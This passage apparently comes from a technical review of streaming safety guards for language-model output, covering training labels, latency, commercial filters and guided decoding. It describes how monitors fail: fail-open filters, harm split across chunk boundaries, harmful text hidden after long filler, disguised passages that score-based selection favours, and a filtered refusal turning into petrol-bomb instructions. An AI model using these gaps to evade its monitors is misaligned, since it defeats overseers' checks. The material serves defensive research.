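The team built a dataset called StreamSafe, with about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 partial ones. Some come from Aegis2.0. For the rest, the team generated harmful-sounding prompts and had language models write both safe and unsafe responses to them. As with Lenin and colleagues' matched pairs, this makes it harder for the guard to rely on the prompt alone.

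Each unsafe response has an annotation that marks the first sentence with unsafe content. Suppose a response has 12 pieces and the harm begins in the fifth. The team takes these prefixes from it:

- the first four pieces, and one shorter prefix chosen at random, both labelled safe
- the first five, six and seven pieces, all labelled unsafe
- the complete response, labelled unsafe

These are boundary labels for whole pieces instead of tokens, and most of them lie close to the onset. From a safe response, the team takes one early prefix and the complete text. (This procedure yields at most six prefixes per response, yet the training set has seven partial conversations for every full one, so the team must have added some in another way.)

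Training starts with full conversations and then adds the prefixes, whose loss gets four times the weight. With the prefixes added, the guard flagged 89 per cent of unsafe WildGuardTest responses within two pieces, up from 61 per cent. The team argues that this gain does not come only from a lower threshold, because it persists at longer prefixes, but a lower threshold would raise detection there too. Comparing the two versions' false positive rates would help settle this, but the team reports only detection for this comparison.

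### Accuracy on five collections

The table compares SentGuard with Qwen's 8-billion-parameter streaming guard. Detection means flagging an unsafe response within its first two pieces. Flagging any prefix of a safe response counts as a false positive.

| | Detection, SentGuard (%) | Detection, Qwen (%) | False positives, SentGuard (%) | False positives, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5 | 76.6 | 7.9 | 10.8 |
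| SafeRLHF | 98.3 | 92.0 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| XSTest | 92.3 | 89.7 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7 | 52.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| StreamSafe | 89.8 | 36.9 | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| Average | 90.5 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 9.3 |

(SentGuard's false positive rate on StreamSafe follows from its reported average.)

On every dataset, SentGuard flags more unsafe responses early, but most of its average lead comes from WildGuardTest and from its own dataset, StreamSafe. As with PGuard, how early a flag comes is measured from the start of the response, not from the point where the unsafe content begins.

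On finished responses, SentGuard's average F1 is 88.7, compared with 88.5 for Qwen3Guard. Without StreamSafe, Qwen3Guard leads by 86.8 to 86.2.

### Fewer calls, and a later first word

The average response in the team's speed analysis has 160 tokens in 16 pieces, so SentGuard runs 16 times, while a guard that scores every token runs 160 times. Each SentGuard call takes 36 milliseconds, for a total of 576. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for their guards, so 160 decisions would take between 384 and 1,520 milliseconds. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed, but SentGuard could save little time or even be slower, despite running a tenth as often.

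Much of this time costs the user nothing because the generator keeps writing during each check. If a check takes D, a piece takes c to write, and the response has M pieces, the team estimates the added time as

(M − 1) · max(0, D − c) + D.

At 160 tokens a second, the generator takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token piece, which is longer than the guard takes to check one. Only the final check adds any time, so the response ends 36 milliseconds later than it would without a guard. At 320 tokens a second, the generator is slightly faster than the guard, and the delay grows to about a tenth of a second. Pausing the generator for every check would add 576 milliseconds at either speed.

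These figures come from a simulation that treats all pieces as equally long. The formula describes when the response ends, but a user may care more about when it starts. At 50 tokens a second, SentGuard needs 200 milliseconds to collect an average first piece and another 36 to check it. Without a guard, the first token would appear after 20 milliseconds. A token-level guard that held back each token would add only the few milliseconds it needs to check that token, though the SentGuard paper didn't time one.

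### Whether token-level verdicts are unstable

SentGuard's team argues that single tokens carry too little meaning to check on their own, so token-level guards give unstable verdicts and frequent false alarms. The team's results give this little support. Qwen's token-level guard had a lower false positive rate than SentGuard on two of the five collections and almost the same rate on a third. The tests also run each guard on prefixes that end where a piece ends, so they don't measure how much verdicts change from one token to the next.

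A guard's training data seems to matter more than how often it runs. Qwen's full-response moderator flagged an average of 18.5 per cent of safe responses, twice the rate of Qwen's streaming guard when both ran at the same points.

Token scores fluctuate, as PGuard's did without a memory, but a developer can handle brief spikes without waiting for a sentence to end. Qwen's guard and Li and colleagues' monitor require several flagged tokens, and Anthropic's probe averages scores. These rules don't help when a guard misclassifies a whole passage, such as advice on preventing overdoses. A sentence-level guard has more context than a token-level guard at the end of a long sentence, but after "Sure," it has hardly any more.

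SentGuard's own verdicts may also be unstable. On WildGuardTest it flags 94.4 per cent of unsafe responses within the first six pieces, but its F1 on finished responses is only 80.0. The published percentages fit a set of 284 unsafe and 1,425 safe responses. With at most 64 false positives, an F1 of 80.0 means that SentGuard flags at most about 82 per cent of the unsafe responses once they are complete. It would then flag at least 12 per cent of the unsafe responses early and pass them at the end. Alternatively, the team may have counted "uncertain" as safe for finished responses.

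### What commercial filters do by default

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to applications built on language models, collects text in chunks of 200 tokens. Each check also covers the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. A harmful passage of up to about 50 tokens therefore always fits within one check, but a longer one may not. Each check also leaves out earlier text. For example, if a response begins with a sentence explaining that it will quote a scam to help readers recognise it, a check 400 tokens later no longer covers that sentence, whereas SentGuard rereads the whole response each time.

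By default, NeMo Guardrails sends each chunk to the user before checking it. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error message, but the user keeps the text. Sending chunks unchecked saves only the time of the check, because in NVIDIA's diagram the toolkit waits for a full chunk in either mode. With 200-token chunks at 50 tokens a second, the user waits four seconds for the first words. Operators can have the toolkit check each chunk before sending it, or use smaller chunks to shorten the wait. NVIDIA's low-delay example uses 50-token chunks with an overlap of 20 tokens.

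By default, Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS that rents out language models, checks text before showing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes an asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and checks it in the background. Once the filter finds a violation, it blocks later chunks. The guide doesn't describe a way to withdraw earlier chunks, and it doesn't specify a chunk size or overlap. The asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information.

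For Bedrock's agents, which carry out tasks for a user, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between filter runs, which the operator can lengthen. Fifty characters is roughly a dozen tokens of English, close to the average piece of text SentGuard checks.

Microsoft's Azure cloud, which offers OpenAI's models, also checks text before showing it by default. It does this in chunks, but Microsoft's *Content streaming* doesn't give their size. Azure's asynchronous filter instead shows each token immediately, and Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is around 250 tokens, or five seconds at 50 tokens a second. In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the message that ends the stream refers to a stretch of 991 characters.

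These messages give the start and end of the text they cover, so an application can find the passage and delete it from the screen. Microsoft strongly recommends a step like this but leaves it to the application. Checks can also overlap. In another example, one message covers characters 44 to 198 and the next covers 44 to 571.

In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the faster mode as a preview for approved customers, but it is now open to all customers.

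| | Text per check | Overlap | Shown before the verdict | Text already shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | about 10 new tokens | whole response so far | no | had passed its check |
| NeMo Guardrails | 200 new tokens | 50 tokens | yes, by default | stays, and the stream ends with an error |
| Amazon Bedrock | not stated; 50 characters for agents | not stated | only in asynchronous mode | stays, and the filter blocks later chunks |
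| Azure | not stated | not stated, but examples overlap | only in asynchronous mode | the application has to delete it |

By default, if Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, the response goes out unfiltered, with an error entry that the application has to look for, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. A stricter service would withhold the response, but then every filter failure would also interrupt harmless conversations. Microsoft says that when the filter works, it adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where the operator has it check text.

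### How much a buffer hides

Suppose a generator writes 50 tokens a second, a guard scores every token, and the text turns harmful at token 101. The display stays 25 tokens behind the generator, so each word appears half a second late.

| The guard fires after token | Last token shown | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 85 | 0 |
| 125 | 100 | 0 |
| 126 | 101 | 1 |
| 140 | 115 | 15 |

The buffer hides the whole leak only if the guard fires within 25 tokens of the onset, counting the onset as the first. The generator produces about two tokens during a 36-millisecond check, so the guard would have to detect the harm by about token 123.

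Doubling the buffer to 50 tokens doubles both the margin and the delay. The response starts later but ends at almost the same time, because the software can release the last tokens together once they pass the check. At this speed, the 40-token buffer that Zhao and colleagues tested would delay the first word by 0.8 seconds, and a 128-token buffer would delay it by about 2.6 seconds. Even 128 tokens would have been too short for a third of their responses that included reasoning.

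Fixed chunks give the guard a less reliable margin than a display that always stays 25 tokens behind. If the system checks tokens 101 to 125 together and the harm begins at 101, the guard sees 25 harmful tokens. If the harm begins at 124, it sees only two and may well pass the chunk. The user then sees those two tokens even if the guard catches the rest in the next chunk. SentGuard ends chunks at punctuation, which makes a chunk less likely to end just after the first words of a harmful sentence, though cutting at commas reduces this benefit.

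Deleting text after it has appeared can still help when the reader is slower than the generator. Someone who reads four words a second takes in perhaps five or six tokens each second, while the generator adds 50. After five seconds, they have read about 30 of 250 tokens, so harmful text that began halfway down may disappear before they reach it. Deletion does not help against a user who records the stream, because the application cannot delete their copy.

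## Using the risk score to choose the next words

A buffer lets the software withhold harmful text, but the user then gets an incomplete answer. The software can instead use the risk score to change what the generator writes. It can make risky words less likely, keep the safest of several short continuations, or delete a passage and have the generator try again. The first two methods need a score that predicts whether the text will become harmful, because they mostly choose between texts that are still harmless.

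### Reweighting the candidates

At each step the generator has a probability p(z) for every candidate token z. Let r(z) be the chance that the response ends up unsafe if it continues with z. The operator wants the probability of z given that the finished response is safe, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

P(z | prefix, safe) = P(z | prefix) · P(safe | prefix, z) / P(safe | prefix).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the new probability is proportional to p(z) · (1 − r(z)). Suppose a response to a dubious request can begin with one of three words:

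| First word | Probability | Risk | Probability × (1 − risk) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.45 |
| "That" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.270 | 0.41 |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.665, the probability that the response would have been safe without any correction. After the correction, "Sure" is still the most likely word, and if the generator wrote the rest without further correction, the risk would fall only from 33.5 to 27.3 per cent. The correction therefore has to be repeated at every token. If the scores are exact, this makes unsafe responses impossible and preserves the relative probabilities of safe ones. The result is the same as generating whole responses until one is safe, but without having to generate the discarded ones.

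A guard that perfectly detected only harm already present in the text would give all three words a risk of 0 and leave their probabilities unchanged. It could steer the generator only when the next word would itself be harmful.

As an algorithm, reweighting looks like this:

1. Take the generator's likeliest candidates, for example the top 200.
2. Score the prefix with each candidate added.
3. Multiply each probability by 1 minus the risk, and rescale so that they add up to 1.
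4. Draw the next token and repeat.

If there are 200 candidates for each token, an ordinary guard has to compute 200 scores per token, or 64,000 for a 320-token response. It can reuse its stored state for the prefix and score the candidates together, but this still takes about 200 times as much computation as a guard that only monitors the text. A scorer with a separate output for every token in the vocabulary needs one call per step, but the developer has to train it for that purpose.

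Researchers first developed this method for purposes other than safety. Earlier systems had also adjusted word probabilities, but they scored whether the text already had the desired property. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to predict whether the finished text would have it. They used inherited labels, as Anthropic later did for its streaming guard.

One test of FUDGE gave GPT-2, an early language model, the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to complete the couplet with the right metre and rhyme and end the sentence. GPT-2 alone never succeeded, a version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21 per cent of the time, and GPT-2 with FUDGE succeeded 44 per cent of the time. In one couplet that had to rhyme with "fear", the system wrote "pretty" so that it could end on "clear", which shows that the classifier was useful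 before the rhyming word. But the text became less natural. Its perplexity, which is higher when another language model gives the text a lower probability, rose from 44 to 71.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, gave the method an adjustable strength. They looked for the probabilities that best balance a high expected reward against staying close to the generator, and found that the solution is proportional to

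p(z) · exp(λ · V(z)),

where V(z) is the expected reward after choosing z, and λ sets the strength. If a safe response earns 1 and an unsafe one 0, V is 1 minus the risk. In the example above, λ = 2 lowers the probability of "Sure" from 0.60 to 0.40, and λ = 10 lowers it to 0.02.

### Discarding the risky candidates

A large λ also magnifies the scorer's errors. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if no score is off by more than 0.1, the errors can shift up to 10 per cent of the total probability at λ = 2 and up to 46 per cent at λ = 10. Their method, value-filtered decoding, therefore excludes every candidate above a risk limit and keeps the relative probabilities of the others the same. In the example, a limit of 0.4 removes "Sure" and gives the other two words probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, while a limit of 0.6 leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

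When candidates above a risk limit are excluded, a scoring error matters only if it moves a candidate across the limit, but its effect can then be large. If the limit is 0.45 and the scorer gives "Sure" a risk of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the word's probability rises from 0 to 0.6.

The software draws one token and scores it. If the token fails, the software draws 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the least risky if none does. It therefore scores one candidate per position for most of the text and 40 where the first token fails. The scorer uses the generator's hidden states, so the generator also has to process each candidate.

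These are the results on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with the risk limit set to disturb no more than a chosen share of safe responses:

| Safe responses the filter may disturb (%) | Harmless (%) | Helpful (%) | Responses left unchanged (%) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 | 68.9 |
| 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
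| 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 61.7 |
| 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 | 57.4 |
| 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 | 44.7 |

The mildest setting did not measurably raise the share of harmless responses above the 84 per cent seen without the filter. It did change about 17 per cent of all responses, but only about 5 per cent of the safe ones, so most of the changes must have been to responses that would otherwise have been harmful. Presumably the filter excluded only the worst words, and the text then continued at a risk just under the limit.

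Compared with the mildest setting, the 45 per cent setting improved harmlessness by nearly 10 points but lowered helpfulness by about 5 points and speed by a tenth. The helpfulness figures have a standard error of about 3.5 points. Part of the drop in helpfulness is intentional, because the judge model counted a refusal to explain a crime as unhelpful.

At similar levels of safety, the filter stayed closer to the generator's original text than reweighting did. It was slightly more helpful on two of the three collections, but not on the third. The harmlessness figures may be too high, because the Llama model that labelled the scorer's training data also judged the results. When the researchers checked 280 of its labels, they disagreed with 24.

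### Keeping the safest of several blocks

Scoring every candidate word takes a lot of computation, and one word often reveals little. Mudgal and colleagues also proposed choosing between longer pieces:

1. The generator writes K different continuations of M tokens each.
2. The guard scores the prefix with each continuation added.
3. The software keeps the one with the lowest risk, shows it and repeats.

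If the generator writes six 32-token continuations at each step and one is kept, a 320-token response needs only 60 guard scores, but the generator has to write 1,920 tokens. It can write the six continuations in parallel, so the main delay for the user is the wait for the first 32 tokens.

The older alternative, best-of-K, is to write K complete responses and keep the best. In a test that rewarded only length, Mudgal and colleagues got about the same result by choosing among 6 candidates for each block as by choosing among 50 complete responses. On helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing blocks clearly beat reweighting single tokens but didn't match best-of-K. Reweighting single tokens improved little on other methods. The scorer may have limited the results, since it picked the response that people preferred 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model that supplied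 its training labels.

Short blocks allow more choices per response. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a higher reward on the lowest-scoring objective when choosing among four blocks of 16 tokens than when choosing among 16 complete responses of 256 tokens.

Each choice moves the text further from what the generator would have written. Mudgal and colleagues measure this distance with the KL divergence, which is 0 when choosing leaves the generator's probabilities unchanged. Each choice among K candidates adds at most ln K − (K − 1)/K. Choosing among four blocks 16 times therefore has a limit of 10.2, compared with 1.8 for choosing once among 16 responses. Mudgal and colleagues looked only at distances below 10, because beyond that models show clear signs of exploiting the reward. At equal distances, longer blocks gave better results, up to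 the 32 tokens they tried.

All this requires a guard that can rank blocks by risk while they are still harmless. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives some evidence that a guard built to detect present harm can do this. The Ant Group team took prefixes that annotators had marked as safe and had a language model continue each one eight times. As the guard's score for the prefix increased through its upper range, the share of unsafe continuations rose from 8 to 43 per cent. The team then simulated discarding the highest-scoring branches, but used existing text, so the guard's choices didn't affect what came next.

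### Deleting a passage and trying again

Rewriting leaves the generator alone until something goes wrong. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, introduced the system with a hidden 40-token buffer in which Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen's streaming guard. It works like this:

1. After every 20 new tokens, the guard checks the prompt and the whole response so far.
2. If the guard flags the text, the software empties the buffer and returns the generator to its earlier state.
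3. The generator refills the buffer, usually with some change to how it chooses words, and the guard checks again. The software allows up to five attempts.

For 320 tokens, this takes 16 guard calls, plus at least one per rewrite. Each rewrite also adds 40 generated tokens.

Hu's team tested several kinds of change with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on BeaverTails prompts. Unguarded, 12.3 per cent of the responses were harmful. Quality in this table is the percentage of comparisons that the response won against one from GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge. The wait is the average number of tokens for which the user sees nothing new:

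| | Harmful (%) | Quality | Wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite with no other change | 10.1 | 58.3 | 66 |
| Add the guard's score to each candidate's, everywhere | 11.6 | 53.1 | – |
| The same, only when rewriting | 6.6 | 56.2 | 61 |
| Avoid an uncensored model's choices, everywhere | 6.6 | 0.01 | – |
| The same, only when rewriting | 4.6 | 49.6 | 58 |
| Have the generator criticise its own text | 4.5 | 56.0 | 57 |

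Changing the generator's choices everywhere did more damage and less good than changing them only after an alarm. The most extreme example is the method that lowers the probability of words an uncensored model would choose, which at full strength ruined nearly every answer, including those that needed no change.

Self-criticism gave the best balance. The generator receives the text that the guard flagged and writes a short reflection beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The reflection becomes part of the answer, so a false alarm can leave an apology in the middle of a harmless answer.

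Trying again helped little because the chance of success depends on how many of the possible continuations from the restart point are harmful. If 90 per cent are harmful, five independent attempts all fail 59 per cent of the time. If half are harmful, all five fail only 3 per cent of the time. The software therefore has to go back to a point where a harmless answer is still reasonably likely.

Hu and colleagues found that with a 20-token buffer, allowing more attempts left the harmful share at about 4.5 per cent, even with a limit of 28 attempts. Longer buffers reduced it to about 1 per cent, with an average wait of 120 tokens. Since their longest buffer was 60 tokens, that wait implies an average of about one rewrite per response. The guard must have triggered rewrites of many harmless answers, or repeated rewrites of some harmful ones. Quality also declined gradually as the wait grew.

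*C-SafeGen* (2026) splits the text by meaning into separate claims and checks each one. A claim passes if the guard's probability for the acceptable category exceeds its probability for the unacceptable one by a set margin. Otherwise, the software goes back. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a claim passes if the required margin is 0.2 but fails if it is 0.5. A larger margin makes the check stricter and the writing slower.

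### How choosing by score finds the guard's mistakes

Using a guard's score to choose text lets the guard's mistakes affect what the generator writes, which doesn't happen when the guard only monitors. A harmful passage that the guard wrongly scores as safe has an advantage over passages it scores correctly. This is a case of what researchers call reward hacking, where the selected text scores well without being good.

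Suppose 69 per cent of the blocks a generator might write are safe, 30 per cent are plainly harmful, and the guard scores all of these correctly. The remaining 1 per cent are harmful but so well disguised that the guard gives them the lowest risk of all. The table shows how often the chosen block is harmful under two rules. The second takes the first block below a risk limit that admits the safe and disguised blocks:

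| Blocks available | Keep the lowest risk (%) | Keep the first that passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 1.4 |

Keeping the block with the lowest risk score works well at first because it eliminates obvious harm. But with 50 blocks, there is a 39.5 per cent chance that at least one contains disguised harm, and the rule always picks such a block when there is one. Taking the first block that passes doesn't favour disguised blocks over safe ones. This is a reason to use filtering and rewriting rather than choose the lowest score from a large set, although filtering and rewriting still let disguised blocks through.

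*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reports the same pattern with complete responses. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy improved at first, then declined because of errors in the reward model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that the problem remains if success means winning pairwise comparisons, and propose a variant that provably avoids it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other remedies, including combining several reward models, which helps if they make different mistakes.

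Einbinder and colleagues tested their filter's tolerance for errors by adding random noise to the scores. On HH-RLHF, noise as large as the scores' normal variation lowered the harmless share only from 93.5 to 92.5 per cent. On another collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, the share fell from 93.5 to 85.0 per cent. But this noise changes at every step, so a harmful passage gets through only if the noise happens to favour it many times. The test doesn't cover a guard that consistently misjudges some kind of text, since that guard would make the same mistake at every step.

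### Prefixes the guard has never seen

Guidance also leads the generator into text it would rarely have written unguided. If the filter excludes "Sure" and every similar opening, the generator may begin in an odd way and then answer the question anyway. In one of Einbinder's examples, a user asks how to make petrol bombs, and the unguided model declines and suggests safer subjects. When the filter rejects one word of that refusal, the model writes a different sentence that still expresses disapproval, but then goes on to describe the device. With exact scores, filtering can't make responses to a prompt less safe on average, but it can still make individual responses less safe.

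A guard trained on the generator's ordinary responses has seen few texts like these, so its scores for them are less reliable. Its forecasts also go out of date once it starts to intervene. If 15 per cent of an opening's continuations are harmful without intervention, the guard learns a risk of 0.15. If later interventions prevent most of that harm, the real risk may be 0.03, and a system that acts on 0.15 will intervene too early.

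A guard trained on unguided text can be retrained on the text that its own guidance produces. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in rounds. It first trains a scorer on four responses per prompt from the unguided generator. It then uses the scorer to guide new responses, scores those with a reward model, and trains the scorer again.

In their summarising task, scorers trained only on unguided text began to do worse once guidance had moved the output a moderate distance from the generator's, while the retrained scorer continued to improve. In a dialogue task where the system chose among blocks, the average reward was 2.8 after one round of training, 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three. On summaries, the second round added only 0.05 to a reward of 4.25. The same reward model supplied the training labels and measured the result, so some of these gains could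 be reward hacking. GPT-4 preferred the guided dialogue to the unguided in 77.5 per cent of comparisons, but the team doesn't report the equivalent figure for a scorer that wasn't retrained.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on jailbreak prompts, with 4,800 for training and 200 for testing. They trained one scorer on responses from Llama 3 and another on responses from an uncensored version of it, then used each scorer to guide both models:

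| | Safe responses, Llama 3 (%) | Safe responses, uncensored version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 92.9 | 65.3 |
| Scorer trained on Llama 3's text | 96.1 | 81.0 |
| Scorer trained on the uncensored model's text | 97.5 | 86.2 |

Llama 3 did slightly better with the other scorer than with its own, which suggests that matching the scorer to its generator isn't what matters most. On 200 prompts, though, so small a difference could be chance. Liu's team suspects that the uncensored model's responses were more varied. Those responses probably also contained many more unsafe examples to learn from. The team didn't test scorers without the later retraining rounds, so this experiment can't show how much those rounds contributed to safety.

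Mudgal and colleagues found that a scorer trained on one of Google's models could, without retraining, guide a larger one about as well as best-of-K. Text from a model the scorer wasn't trained on is therefore not always a serious problem, at least when the two models are closely related.

Retraining can correct scores for unfamiliar prefixes and update the forecasts, because both errors come from missing examples. It can't correct a mistake that the judge also makes. If the judge labels the disguised blocks safe, guidance produces more of them, and the next guard, trained on those labels, gives them even lower risk scores. Breaking that cycle requires labels from people or from a judge that makes different mistakes.

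## How the labels and training texts compare

A guard's scores can reflect only the labels and training texts its developers chose, whether the scores are used to stop a response or to steer it. Nobody seems to have trained the same guard on the same texts with each kind of label, so the easiest way to compare the labels is to apply them all to one response.

### One response under five schemes

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars, and the generator answers in five parts:

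1. Restatement: "You're asking how thieves get into locked cars."
2. Caveat: "Doing this to someone else's car is a crime."
3. Overview: "Most thieves just look for a door that someone forgot to lock."
4. Harmful step: "To open a locked one, [working instructions]."
5. Closing remark: "Always park somewhere well lit."

Real responses follow this pattern. In Li and colleagues' FineHarm, an answer about breaking into email accounts first condemns the practice, then lists the steps, and finally asks the reader not to follow them.

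In the table, 0 means safe and 1 means unsafe. The future-risk labels apply at the end of each part. For the five parts in order, we assume that 6, 3, 7, 16 and 16 out of 16 continuations turn out unsafe. We also assume that all the judges are right.

| Scheme | Restatement | Caveat | Overview | Harmful step | Closing remark | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 for content words, 0 for the rest | 0 | reacting to keywords |
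| Inherited label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | false alarms at harmless openings |
| Boundary found by rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 until the instructions begin, then 1 | 1 | stopping late |
| Future risk | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | cutting off answers that would have stayed safe |
| Constructed onset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 from "To" | 1 | reacting to the join between the two parts |

Under the harmful-words scheme, "open" and "locked" count as harmful in the fourth part, although "locked" is harmless in the first. A guard that can't distinguish the two uses of "locked" will score the word regardless of context. The inherited label marks even the caveat as unsafe, which trains the guard to treat caveats as unsafe unless many safe responses contain similar ones.

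The rollout boundary is closest to where the harm starts, unless the rollout models decline so often that the label comes late.

Only the future-risk label falls and rises again before the harm. It drops after the caveat because more of the continuations then decline to help. With a threshold of 0.5, a guard that had learned these values would let the overview through, but rollouts from less cautious models could push its label over the threshold. (For the last token of a response, Kavumba and colleagues use the verdict on the finished text, since there is nothing left to sample.)

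A constructed onset marks where the safe part and the harmful continuation meet, but the harm may start a few words later. For example, "To open a locked one," could also introduce advice to call a locksmith. Lenin and colleagues put extra weight on tokens near the onset, so any words mislabelled in this way count for more.

### What the labels cost

The methods differ far more in how much computation labelling takes than in the labels they produce. The figures below are for an unsafe response of 500 tokens, with 16 rollouts from each prefix and an average of 250 tokens left to write. StreamGuard uses 16 rollouts, and the row for boundaries uses the same number because the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't give one.

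| Scheme | Verdicts from judge models | Rollouts | Tokens to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful words | up to 3 on the response, 1 pass over its sentences | 0 | about 500 |
| Inherited label | 1, or none if the team requested a harmful response | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary found by rollouts | 8,000, plus up to 500 on prefixes | 8,000 | 2 million |
| Future risk, every eighth position | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 250,000 |
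| Constructed onset, with a safe twin | 2 | 0 | about 1,000 |

The harmful-words scheme needs about 500 generated tokens per response because the labelling model copies out the whole response, sentence by sentence. Constructing an onset means writing two new responses, so this method can't label existing text. For 10,000 unsafe responses, the totals are 20 billion tokens for rollout boundaries, 2.5 billion for future risk and 10 million for constructed pairs.

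Qwen's team could probably have found the same boundaries with much less computation. The rollouts and the judge both have to flag a prefix, so their order doesn't affect the label. If the judge went first, the team would need rollouts only from prefixes the judge flagged, and could stop at the first one the rollouts confirmed. In the car example, the first three parts would need no rollouts.

Future-risk labels take more work than onset labels because they also require rollouts for safe answers to harmful prompts. FineHarm has 12,837 harmful responses, but 18,768 responses, harmful or safe, to harmful prompts. A team labelling FineHarm for future risk would therefore have to process 46 per cent more responses than one looking only for onsets.

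A judge can also find the boundary in existing text by quoting the first unsafe passage, as Lenin and colleagues had one do for their first corpus. That takes one short answer instead of thousands of rollouts, but nobody has compared such quotations with rollout boundaries on the same responses. In the work on mathematical solutions that inspired Qwen's method, a judge located errors better than rollouts did.

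None of the five schemes needs people to label every response. People mainly check the models' work. For example, the vote among Qwen's models on whole responses had an F1 above 90 on a human-labelled set.

None of these labels needs the generator's internal states, though a future-risk label fits best if the generator writes the continuations. The two-model comparison that Li and colleagues rejected needed more than text, because they had to run both models on every response to get each model's probabilities.

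### Who wrote the texts, and where the harm begins

A guard can mistake a model's writing style for harm, which Lenin and colleagues suspect happened when different models wrote the two answers in their early pairs. They had already used several models for their first corpus so that the guard wouldn't learn any one model's style. But models with safety training wrote the refusals and hedged answers, while models with less of it wrote the harmful ones. Adding more models doesn't help if each writes mainly one kind of answer. It seems best to have the same model write both answers in a pair and to use many models across the pairs.

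The training texts should also come from a generator similar to the one the guard will monitor, as the tests on StreamGuardBench in *Kelp* indicate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which compares ways of turning a guard's scores into alarms, gives related evidence. All the methods kept false alarms under control, but how much harm they detected depended strongly on the guard's training. For FineHarm, the researchers used the 1.5-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor, which Li and colleagues had trained on that dataset. For Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, they had no guard trained specifically for the task. The two datasets differ in other ways too, so the size of the gap in detection is hard to interpret, but a better decision rule evidently didn't make up for weak scores.

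The evidence on where harm should begin in training responses comes from HaloGuard 2.0. Its base guard was trained on few unsafe responses that open safely, and it often flagged text too early. The corrective model was trained on many such responses and was better than the average of the two models at detecting harm that begins late. However, the corrective corpus also introduced matched pairs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the late onsets. Only 15 per cent of the unsafe responses in the two corpora combined start safely.

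### Shared prompts

Pairing each prompt with both a safe and an unsafe answer keeps a guard model from inferring the label from the prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues' failed relabelling suggests that adding safe answers isn't enough without matching unsafe ones.

Qwen's team also used pairs, but of prompts. For example, it matched "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the guard wouldn't treat the word "make" as dangerous. This helps the guard judge prompts, but it doesn't stop a streaming guard from judging a response by its prompt, since the bomb question may still appear only with harmful answers in the training data.

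Having several responses to the same prompt helps train a guard only if some are labeled safe and others unsafe. PolyGuardMix, the multilingual collection that Lenin and colleagues used, has over a million responses to roughly 660,000 prompts. They consider this well suited to training an output guard, but they don't report how many prompts have both safe and unsafe responses.

### Length

In FineHarm, harmful responses average 416 words, while benign answers to harmful prompts average 163. An answer to a harmful prompt that has passed 300 words is therefore probably harmful, so length can indicate the label. Harmful responses make up 68 per cent of the answers to harmful prompts but 84 per cent of their words. If a team used inherited labels and gave every word equal weight in the loss, the training would overstate how common harmful responses are. Li and colleagues found harmful words spread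 fairly evenly through the responses and concluded that the guard was unlikely to learn a shortcut based on position. Their finding doesn't rule out a shortcut based on length, because it doesn't account for the benign responses that had already ended.

Lenin and colleagues' multilingual guard can't flag a response of one or two tokens, because its decision rule requires three high scores in a row. Long responses are also a problem. Lenin and colleagues trained on at most 2,048 tokens, while Kavumba and colleagues allowed 8,192, and an attacker could exploit the shorter limit by placing harmful text after a long stretch of harmless filler. To address this at runtime, Lenin and colleagues score one window at the start of a long response and another at the end, which leaves the middle of very long responses unscored.

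Guards need separate training examples of text written by reasoning models. Lenin and colleagues note that such a model may discuss a harmful request for several hundred tokens before declining it, but they trained their guard only on final answers. Qwen's team included reasoning in its training data and still found unsafe content harder to detect promptly in reasoning. No one has varied the length of training texts alone, so the case for balancing it is mostly theoretical.

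### Language

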